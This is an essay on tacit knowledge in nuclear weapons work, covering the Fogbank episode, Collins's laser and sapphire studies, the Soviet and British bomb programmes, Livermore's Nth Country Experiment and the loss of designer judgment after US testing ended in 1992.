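# Fogbank and the loss of tacit know-how in nuclear weapons work

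## Tacit knowledge, and how the United States stopped making new warheads

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that the United States needed in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles. Its weapons plants had to learn to make the material again. The episode is a well-known example of a wider worry about nuclear weapons work. Much of the skill lies in people and their working habits, so a country that stops for a decade or two may keep all its drawings and still be unable to do the work.

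The worry rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is set down in words, numbers, drawings or code, which people can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, and it passes mainly through shared work. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi defined both in nearly these terms in a 1995 study of weapon designers, and Carrigan (2007) quotes their definitions in *Learning to build the bomb*. MacKenzie and Spinardi went on to argue that a large enough loss of tacit knowledge would amount to a partial "uninvention" of the bomb.

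The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even hold an entirely wrong theory of it. He argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on its parts, and that turning attention to the parts spoils it. A batsman who looks at his bat, for example, misses the ball. Motion studies can identify some of the movements, which helps in training, but a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover the knack of putting them together. He thought the same of medical diagnosis, where the textbook list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

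Not everyone agrees that such knowledge cannot be put into words. In *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, Nyiri (1988) doubted that cycling was inarticulable in principle, since its mathematics can be written down, and recalled learning it by falling off, not from a master. He also cited diagnostic computer programs, whose builders had extracted working rules of thumb from experts, slowly and with difficulty. Nyiri did believe that some knowledge dies with the tradition that carries it, but he doubted that the usual examples prove this. The dispute matters while the experts are still at work, because a manager has to decide whether paying for better documents or for continued practice will preserve the skill. If the experts leave before anyone asks them to describe what they did, it hardly matters whether they could have done so.

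### The TEA laser

The bicycle and bedside examples make it plausible that tacit knowledge exists, but the sociologist Harry Collins supplied evidence that a lack of it can stop competent physicists from building a machine whose design is in print. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser working at atmospheric pressure that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. He later did interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Success was easy to judge, because a laser either works or does not.

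Nobody he spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory except the Canadian one learned from a group that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved someone moving between laboratories for a period. Two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser failed. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work or find out why, and gave up.

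Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that researchers publish enough to prove they have done something, but never enough to let others do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Even fuller documents did not remove the need for contact. When a journal eventually printed an unusually complete set of instructions, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, an American university group trying to follow it began by telephoning the authors about the tolerances. After the call, the group decided to machine the electrodes from a different material.

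Collins's study of a dozen laboratories supports a limited claim, that documents alone were a poor way of acquiring this skill and people who had done the work were a much better one. Collins conceded that he had picked a field which suited his thesis, one so new that little of its know-how had entered anybody's ordinary training. He also allowed that a group might reinvent the laser with no help, and a British and a French laboratory had come within about six months of the Canadians on the more advanced version. The limitation to new fields does not rule out weapons work, since a production line that restarts with new staff is a new field for them.

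### What the Glasgow physicists could not read

Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), helps show more precisely what the documents leave out. It examines a measurement that a group at Moscow State University had reported for some twenty years and that no Western laboratory could repeat. The group was measuring the quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly vibrations in a material die away. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. The Moscow group claimed values for sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature, while nobody elsewhere had got past about 50 million.

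The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and measures how quickly the ringing fades. The slower it fades, the higher the quality factor, or Q. Nearly any mistake drains energy and lowers the measured Q, so the skill is in hanging the cylinder. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow experimenter then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group continued alone for three weeks, trying twenty different suspensions with a crystal that the Moscow laboratory's notebooks later showed to be worse than its owner had said. They measured a Q above 100 million only after the Moscow experimenter had come back for another week in June 1999. They got a similar figure from an American-grown crystal, which counts against the suspicion that the result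 depended on special Russian sapphire. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

With a willing teacher, it took about a year. Collins attributed only part of the twenty-year delay to missing tacit knowledge, and he noted that an Australian group had briefly reported an independent replication. Still, one can say in some detail what the visits conveyed.

Some knowledge goes unshared because an expert conceals it or a journal has no room to print it, as when a cook hands over a recipe but leaves out an essential ingredient. A visit often reveals what was left out. This case is the least interesting philosophically, but it is unlikely to be rare in weapons work, where secrecy is a legal duty.

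Other things go unsaid because nobody thinks to say them. A woman lending her house explains the boiler and the alarm but forgets to mention that the front door opens only if one lifts the handle, which she has done without thinking for years. Collins called this "mismatched salience", meaning that the expert does not realise the learner needs telling and the learner does not know what to ask. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. The Russian spent half that time and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement, so he could make many more trials. He also hung the crystal on a very short thread. A published diagram did show a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. Collins recalled a similar case with the TEA laser in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific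 knowledge*. Builders who had visited another laboratory made a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Builders who had only the circuit diagram stood the capacitor on the bench, which left the connecting lead too long for the laser to work.

There are also things that an expert has to show. No recipe conveys how dough should feel when one has kneaded it enough. The Moscow group had stated in a book that a film of fat, pork fat for example, was important where the thread touches the crystal, but there is no vocabulary for the right amount. With too much the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the band of grease by eye. (The Russian sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, a method that turned out to work only for people with the right skin.)

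The last kind is the most troublesome, because the practitioners themselves do not recognise it. A baker's loaves might rise well for years because their shelf is above a warm pipe, though she doesn't know the pipe matters. When she moves house and follows the same recipe, the bread fails. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), the working-paper version of the sapphire study, gives the example of the varnish on Stradivarius's violins. On Collins's account, people had only just recognised the varnish's importance, centuries after Stradivarius passed it on to his apprentices. In the laser study, a laboratory succeeded because of the inductance of its transformer, which everybody then thought insignificant, and only a visiting Canadian with long experience noticed it.

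The baker's shelf is an unrecognised dependence, meaning a condition that a process relies on without anyone, including the people who run it, knowing that it matters. The term overlaps with tacit knowledge but differs from it. An apprentice who imitates everything his master does will pick up a habit that neither of them understands, so a skill of this sort can survive as long as people keep working side by side. But the warm pipe is not part of anyone's skill or knowledge. If the condition lies in a building, a supplier or an impurity, the process can fail even when all the old staff are still working on it, and interviewing them will not reveal the condition.

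Practitioners also sometimes think a detail matters when it doesn't. One laboratory that supplied the laser design gave the impression that the electrodes needed very exact machining, and a group that tried to meet this standard found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

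Collins listed a fifth kind, the ability that lets people speak their own language grammatically without knowing the rules, but it played no real part in the sapphire case. The Glasgow group learned above all how many failures to expect before a success, so Collins proposed that scientists publish a rough count of the attempts a result had taken. Without that count, people who later read an archived procedure have little idea how long to persist or how much time to allow.

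### The weapons complex and the end of testing

In the United States these skills belong to the weapons complex, the government-owned and mostly contractor-run sites that design, make and maintain nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within the Department of Energy, has run the complex since 2000. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists three design laboratories and four production plants. The laboratories are Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear part of a warhead, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. The plants are Y-12 in Tennessee, which works with uranium; Kansas City in Missouri, which makes non-nuclear components; Savannah River in South Carolina, which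 handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen; and Pantex in Texas, which assembles the weapons and takes them apart. Most US test explosions took place at the Nevada test site, north-west of Las Vegas.

During the Cold War, the laboratories designed a warhead, tested it in Nevada and passed it to the plants, and they were usually working on a successor before it grew old. This work kept designers and makers in practice without a separate programme for the purpose.

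The cycle ended within a few years. Rocky Flats in Colorado, the plant that made the plutonium cores, stopped production in 1989. The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn, and President Clinton extended it the following year. In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy ended weapons work at two more plants, Mound in Ohio and Pinellas in Florida, and moved the remaining work elsewhere. At the surviving sites, production lines for particular parts and materials fell idle once there were no new warheads to supply.

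Congress had meanwhile chosen stockpile stewardship to take the place of the cycle. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994 required the Department of Energy to set up this programme for keeping warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosive tests. It relies on computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the inspection of weapons drawn from the stockpile. In January 1996 the department added life extension programmes, each of which refurbishes an existing type of warhead to serve for another 20 to 30 years. The laboratories determine which components need replacing, the plants make and install them, and the laboratories then certify that the changes have not harmed the weapon's yield, safety or reliability.

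The absence of testing affects the makers at that last step. A test explosion in 1980, say, is evidence about the device that exploded, and about a later copy to the extent that the copy matches it in the respects that matter. Designers who knew exactly which respects those were could vary everything else freely, but Collins's physicists knew this only imperfectly about a laser that they could switch on every day. When the knowledge is incomplete, the cautious course is to change nothing, even if some of the original precision was needless. The old tests provide less support for a weapon made with a substitute material. Advocates of the substitute must argue from calculations and partial experiments that the difference is harmless, because they are not allowed to perform the one experiment that would settle the matter. Substitution is still possible, and may be necessary if a supplier has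 closed or a safety rule has changed. But avoiding changes makes the refurbished weapon depend on whether a plant can repeat, closely enough, work that its predecessors did decades earlier and that written specifications capture poorly.

The refurbishment of the B61, an Air Force bomb, shows how hard it can be to replace an original material. NNSA planned to reuse a critical material from the old bombs and set delivery dates before establishing that it could. GAO found that further tests ruled out reuse, and that NNSA spent an extra $11 million developing an alternative it then could not produce. NNSA met its schedule only because changed objectives allowed the original material back into the design, decommissioned bombs of another variety could supply it, and the number of bombs to be refurbished fell to less than a third of the plan. Each refurbished bomb cost almost twice as much as planned.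 GAO blamed an unrealistic schedule and military requirements that nobody had properly reviewed. Because the substitute failed in production, before certification could become the obstacle, and NNSA had to take the original material from old bombs, the case is better evidence of how little manufacturing margin remained than of how hard substitutes are to certify.

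## Copying the bomb: how far documents carried other countries

Foreign governments tried to repeat the work of Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, long before American plants had to repeat their predecessors' work. Two countries, the Soviet Union and Britain, began with a good description of the device they meant to copy. In a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi used these programmes to test how far documents can replace people.

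MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the record of later nuclear weapons programmes fits the view that much of the skill is tacit better than the view that explicit knowledge is enough. Those programmes either learned from people who had done the work or, more often, painstakingly rebuilt what those people knew. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the nuclear material, the published physics and a detailed diagram with practical instructions should find the rest fairly easy, just as it is easier to copy a computer program than to write one. But if much of the skill is tacit, a team without access to the people who have it must create it again, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier the second time. The result may also differ from the original even when the team wants an exact copy.

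### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to the first recruits in five lectures. Some physicists thought little remained to be done. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the bomb would be easy once the factories had made enough plutonium. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had guessed that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only a little. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000.

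Some of this growth had nothing to do with skill. For example, the project's leaders decided to purify plutonium at Los Alamos, which added work that the first plan had left out. In 1944 the laboratory also discovered that plutonium from the production reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had studied, so it had to abandon one of its designs. That was a gap in explicit knowledge, since anyone could have used the measurement once someone had recorded it.

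Much of the remaining trouble was practical. The physicists had expected to buy some equipment from the armed forces but found that nothing suitable existed. They hired an entomologist and other biologists for their experience in handling very small samples. When the theoretical work became too formal, a British visitor with long experience in a related branch of physics supplied most of the simple, intuitive arguments that gave the others a physical understanding of the problem. The organisation began as something like a large university physics department but came to assign each newcomer a narrow task.

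So the published physics of 1943 left most of the work undone. What kind of knowledge filled the gap is less clear. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that metallurgists and engineers might have supplied the missing knowledge in explicit form. They thought the histories suggested it was tacit, but the historians had not been asking this question. The later programmes are better evidence, because some of them had written records of much of what Los Alamos had learned.

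### The Soviet and British copies

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come to Los Alamos with a British delegation, gave a Soviet courier a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram. Later that year Soviet intelligence passed his material to Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and to a few trusted colleagues. They had already started their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Nobody from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, ever joined them.

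The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, four years after receiving the documents. This was slightly longer than the whole Manhattan Project had taken. Khariton had to justify asking for 70 people to staff the new design centre, and he eventually needed many times that number. According to Khariton, Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, and the centre's staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The scientists knew little about production, and in 1948 General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, became Khariton's deputy to take charge of the engineering. The finished bomb was very close to the American one, with differences that those involved called minor.

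The documents did save the Soviet team some effort. Together with the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 history of the Manhattan Project, they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Khariton's testimony also deserves some scepticism, because as a leader of the Soviet programme he had an obvious reason to credit his own staff over a spy.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, a few of them in central roles. American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and under the wartime agreement the British had left their written records behind. When Britain started its own programme in 1947, the Los Alamos veterans helped to write a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work done there. Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had helped him remember the work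 unusually well, and because he alone had taken papers away.

The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But none of them had worked on every part of the project, and they could know what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. They had to invent some of the manufacturing techniques, which the women on the production line then had to practise and perfect. They also had to redo experiments whose numerical results had stayed in America. In November 1944 British planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The test took place that October, after five years' work.

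The British bomb also differed from the American one. William Penney, who led the project, changed the design in 1950, and his team changed it again in 1951. MacKenzie and Spinardi took these changes as a sign of how hard copying is, but the reason for the first change weakens their argument. The British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board, and then worried about the safety of their alternative. Even a team able to copy the American bomb perfectly might have made the same choice.

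Britain's programme took five years with the help of former Los Alamos staff, a year longer than the Soviet Union took with only documents. If speed depended mainly on contact with experienced people, Britain should have been faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi attributed the British delay partly to a shortage of resources for making nuclear material and partly to other government bodies' refusal to release skilled staff. Stalin, by contrast, gave his programme enormous priority. The length of a programme therefore reflects its priority at least as much as its know-how.

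| Programme | Start | First test | On paper at the start | Weapons veterans | Still to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Published nuclear physics | None | Nearly all the practical work |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description and diagram, Smyth Report | None | Production methods; repeated the experiments |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Manual written from memory | More than twenty | Manufacturing methods; lost experimental results |
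| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known foreign design | None known | Mostly engineering |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some Soviet plant designs, later a few shredded notes | None on the staff | Mostly engineering |

France and China are less direct evidence for the same point, since MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that either began by copying a foreign bomb. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype in 1957 and then withheld it. Chinese weapon designers remembered the Soviet specialists sent to them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", but when these men went home in 1960 they left behind shredded papers that were still legible and useful. China needed about nine years and several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to look for uranium and refine it, so little of that time can be attributed to the difficulty of designing a weapon.

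Pakistan would be the most telling case if it were better documented. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test, yet Pakistani engineers still took several years to master part of it. One official compared the design to a cookbook recipe, which does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. These accounts come from officials' remarks to reporters and from outside analysts, and neither China nor Pakistan has opened its files.

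A programme marked "none" in the table's column for weapons veterans could still have learned from skilled people as well as from documents. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work, but often sent their own scientists abroad early on and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mainly in peaceful nuclear technology. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that civil nuclear work can supply some of the tacit knowledge a weapons programme needs.

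### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment of the 1960s seems to suggest the opposite. Officials in Washington were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would be next to acquire the bomb. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore (now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) wanted to know whether a few able physicists who were new to weapons work could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, describes how the laboratory ran the experiment.

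Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The rules called for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, one that even in small numbers would affect a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. They held security clearances, because American law treats any nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, but they were to stay away from classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow or a surprised look would give something away. The managers evidently believed that an expert's face could convey things the open literature did not.

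The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the design had its "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

Accounts differ on whether they succeeded. The laboratory told other agencies that they had, and a State Department notice announcing one of the briefings referred to a workable design. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the report on the experiment, had told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. But the report also contained a critique by two other Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes their finding that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with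 the young physicists' figures, and their view that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, found no hint in the report that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the Energy Department removed the conclusions about the design's practicability before it released the report, as Burr explained in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003).

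Popular accounts usually take the success for granted. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), for example, concludes that the obstacle for a new nuclear state is access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. Hardly anyone disputes that the material is important. But nobody at Livermore built the device, so the claim about know-how follows only if know-how means the ability to produce a design on paper.

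The experiment assumed that the Nth country already had laboratories, explosives plants and fabrication shops. An appendix to the report put the cost of a reactor and its processing plants at about $60 million, with several hundred people to run them. The physicists apparently gave enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from. But the Soviet team also had a detailed description, and the British veterans could list every component, and both still spent years learning how to manufacture what they needed. A designer working only on paper does not find out that a shop cannot hold a tolerance, or that a batch of material fails for no visible reason, so even a favourable verdict from Livermore's experts would have applied only to the drawings.

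On this reading, the experiment fits the history of Los Alamos fairly well. Oppenheimer guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, but Los Alamos had a staff of 3,000. If the laboratory's favourable verdict on the experiment was right, three physicists did roughly the theoretical part of the job in three years, with the help of computers and twenty years of published research. Oppenheimer's guess may have been reasonable for the design but badly wrong for the rest of the work needed to build a bomb.

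The three also had an advantage that Los Alamos had lacked, since they knew that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that the big secret had been "that the thing went off". MacKenzie and Spinardi compared this kind of knowledge to what a child learns by watching somebody ride a bicycle. The child does not learn how to ride, but does learn that it can be done and that early failures are no reason to give up. Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The National Security Archive reads this as a reference to tacit knowledge.

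### What else could have slowed the copies

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raised the hardest objection to the historical argument. Nearly every programme they compared had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and producing the material was usually by far the larger job. The workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State peaked at 45,000. A country with perfect drawings and veteran designers could still wait years for its plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore declined to say how many years it takes to design a weapon.

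The time countries took to move from atomic to hydrogen bombs can be explained in two ways. The United States took seven years. Of the four countries known to have followed, three were quicker, and China took only three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that tacit knowledge matters less at this stage, and also noted that doubts about feasibility had held the Americans back. But by then each of the four later countries had factories for nuclear material and staff who had built a bomb. Perhaps a lack of factories, rather than of tacit knowledge, had slowed their work on the atomic bomb.

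Caution is another possible cause. Governments were often in a hurry, and the British team spent its last year racing to meet a 1952 target date. But nuclear material was so expensive that, as MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out, nobody had an incentive to skimp on the design work, so even a team with excellent instructions might have rehearsed at length. The Soviet scientists had a further reason to check every figure, because they could not be sure that a spy's papers were accurate. Repeated experiments therefore do not prove that the written results were inadequate, since teams may only have been unwilling to risk several years' production of plutonium on them.

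From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily on its weapons programme, bought machinery and software abroad and searched the open literature thoroughly, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi cited the judgement that its weak point was a shortage of skilled people. Iraq was also short of nuclear material. In 1981 an Israeli air raid had disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, which left it to pursue a more difficult route.

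The historian Michael Aaron Dennis drew a more modest conclusion from much the same record. His 2013 review in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, began with what a new nuclear state needs: material, several kinds of scientist, processing plants, money, institutions able to run a very large construction project, and somewhere to test. Dennis added tacit knowledge to this list. A programme that lacks it will probably fail more often in its early stages, spend more and take longer, but it will probably not stop. He called tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay is still useful to an intelligence service because it gives diplomacy time to work.

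Dennis's version claims less and is easier to defend, but it is not independent confirmation. He retold much the same story as MacKenzie and Spinardi for the Soviet and British cases, and referred readers to them for France and China. His prediction of more early failures also fits poorly with their observation, as of 1995, that every foreign programme's first test seemed to have worked. The prediction may still be right, because failures in a workshop would be much less visible to the public than a failed explosion. Dennis also doubted that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons plant that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had reportedly promised, but the plant seems never to have arrived.

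Dennis also warned against treating the amount of tacit knowledge in a task as fixed. A standard method of copying DNA once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. A new weapons programme could likewise buy some of what teams in the 1940s lacked, so it may face shorter delays than they did. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly accepted this argument. They also accepted that a country content with a crude weapon might need less skill than any programme on record, since all the well-documented ones had aimed at something better.

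Even with detailed documents, both copying teams had to do a great deal of experiment and practical invention. This holds even if scarce plutonium set the date of the first test, but the comparison does not support a claim about the number of years the teams needed. It also does not show how much of the knowledge they lacked could never have been written down and how much was simply missing from these particular papers. Fuchs was a theoretical physicist, and a production engineer would have given the Soviets different notes.

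The closest thing to a controlled trial took place inside the United States. Livermore opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's records and the American stock of nuclear material. Only a small minority of its staff had designed a weapon, and poor relations between the two laboratories sometimes made it difficult to work together. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed, the first so badly that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore did not have a success until March 1955. Neither a shortage of material nor secrecy between governments can explain this. But Livermore had set out to do something different from Los Alamos, so its failures show how inexperienced designers fared with a new idea, and don't tell us how they would have fared with a copy.

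## Weapon designers after testing ended in 1992

Livermore's designers recovered from their failures of 1953 by testing again, but American designers could not do this after September 1992, when testing ended. MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 paper comparing national bomb programmes also dealt with this change. It used interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, including weapon designers and people who ran the computing. MacKenzie and Spinardi sought no security clearance and asked only about unclassified matters, so the interviews cover how designers worked but not what they designed.

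By the 1980s, weapon design seemed unlikely to depend much on tacit knowledge. It had become routine, and some people in the laboratories found it dull. During the Second World War, women had done the arithmetic on mechanical calculators, but the laboratories now had some of the fastest computers in the world. The designers' simulation programs, which they called codes, had between 100,000 and a million lines and were based mostly on undisputed physics.

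### Why the codes were not enough

The designers said they could not rely on a computer code alone. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that nobody could even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them. Another thought the codes accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Every code therefore contained approximations and some values that its builders could get only from experiments. They adjusted each code against test results, and designers would not use a new one until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even so, the next test almost never matched the prediction exactly. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it, and some weapons fell well short for reasons nobody had managed to explain.

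A correct prediction was also only limited evidence that a designer's model was right. A nuclear explosion destroys nearby sensors almost at once, and putting instruments inside the device would have stopped it from working. Designers therefore mostly learned the overall result of an explosion and had to infer the sequence of events behind it. Several models could fit the same result, and one that did might still be badly wrong about a slightly different device. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were meant to improve understanding of the physics rather than to try out a particular weapon, but they had the same limitation.

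Designers filled the gap with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a code to trust, which approximations would do, and how much a variation in temperature, age or manufacture would matter. A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

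One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook and failed, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi took this as a sign that much of it was tacit, but the remark could also mean that each year's tests changed the knowledge faster than anyone could write it down. If so, the end of testing should have made the textbook easier to write.

Designers also exercised judgment together. Younger designers took their simulation results to colleagues with test experience, and no design went into production without intensive review. The plants relied on the designers' judgment too. When a part was nicked or scratched, the plant often could not afford to discard it or test it fully, so it sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the defect mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for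 each weapon system. Production workers also had to use their own judgment. In one step they had to recognise a clean metal surface by a slight change in its appearance, and engineers who tried to replace them with instruments found none as good as the human eye.

One reason to discount some of this testimony is that the laboratories were campaigning against a test ban, and the claim that only designers with nuclear test experience can look after the stockpile helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the few laboratory members who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgment. Nor did the computing specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that the codes were sufficient. This is a fairly good answer, but people who work together for years may come to share a flattering view of their trade, whatever they think of a test ban.

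The other reason is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons. The armed forces wanted as much explosive power as possible for a given weight, and the two laboratories competed to supply it. This pushed some designs towards what the designers called "the cliff", where small changes have large effects on performance. Everyone agreed that such designs called for experience. Larger and simpler weapons tolerate small changes better. How much judgment a stockpile needs therefore depends in part on how much margin its designers left, and the United States entered the test moratorium with weapons from a period when designers had put efficiency ahead of margin.

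### The uninvention prediction

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge might vanish if the design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for long enough, "say, two generations", and the old designers had no new generation to teach. People could still make nuclear weapons afterwards, but they would have to partly reinvent them, because copying the remaining objects, drawings and instructions would not be enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this uninvention in an important but qualified sense, because people would still know that a bomb was possible and civil nuclear work would preserve some of the skills.

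The United States has not met these conditions. It cancelled its orders for new weapons in 1992, but the laboratories kept many of their designers, hired others and continued to work on the existing warheads. If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, two generations from 1992 will end between 2042 and 2052. The record since 1992 therefore cannot confirm or refute the prediction.

In a second version of the argument, which applies more directly here, a country keeps its weapons but loses much of the skill behind them. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this kind of accidental uninvention quite plausible, and the anthropologist Laura McNamara quotes their questions about it in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006). Designers who had taken a weapon all the way to a test would grow old, leave and die, while the weapons kept changing in small ways and somebody had to decide whether the changes mattered. MacKenzie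 and Spinardi asked whether explicit knowledge would be enough for that, and whether judgment would survive and for how long. They gave no date, and the loss they described could happen even while weapons work continued.

Many designers dreaded having to rely mainly on simulation, and one fear was that successors with no test experience would trust the codes too much. The fear is reasonable, because people who have only run simulations have had less chance to learn how wrong a code can be. They have mostly seen the code match old tests, because its builders adjusted it until it did. A designer who has fired tests has seen a careful prediction miss by a quarter, or a device fall short for no reason that anyone could find. Designers need a sense of the usual size of the error, much as Collins's Glasgow physicists needed to know how many failures to expect. Those who lack it may not notice,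 since nothing in their daily work shows them that it is missing.

### Knowledge spread across the specialties

The 1995 interviews may overstate the designers' contribution, since designers neither built their own devices nor ran their own tests. A complicated test could take several years to prepare, cost tens of millions of dollars and employ hundreds of people, among them drillers, crane operators, machinists, geologists, radiochemists and electricians. McNamara was confident that no single person had ever understood every part of conducting one. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly recognised this and called judgment communal, but they relied heavily on the accounts of designers, who are the people most likely to treat their own judgment as central.

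Specialists also needed to know how to work with one another. According to McNamara, every test brought together a new combination of experts who each understood how their job related to the others. A designer worried about an ageing part, for instance, has to know which materials scientist to ask, how to phrase the question, and how much to trust the answer.

It is unclear whether spreading the knowledge this way makes the loss of skill more or less likely. If many people share the knowledge, a few retirements do less harm. But specialists learn to work together mostly by doing so, and a nuclear test had brought all of them together on a single job with a fixed date. Without such jobs, each specialty might keep its own skills while the habit of combining them fades. An expert interviewed before retirement can describe his own part fairly well, but any one member would find it harder to describe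 how the whole group worked. McNamara concluded that finding new work to bring the specialties together mattered much more than capturing old knowledge.

The end of testing affected specialties differently. The physicists who built instruments for underground tests had belonged to some of the most powerful groups at Los Alamos. Recruitment to their division fell steeply after 1992, and one group lost most of its members to retirement between 1996 and 2000. The study of ageing weapons, by contrast, became more important. It had been less necessary during the Cold War. *Representing Time* (McNamara 2002) notes that the laboratories expected to replace a weapon after 15 to 20 years, and that the average age of the stockpile never passed 15 years. Once the government decided to keep the same weapons indefinitely, ageing became a central problem, and people learned things about it that the designers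 of the 1970s had not needed to know.

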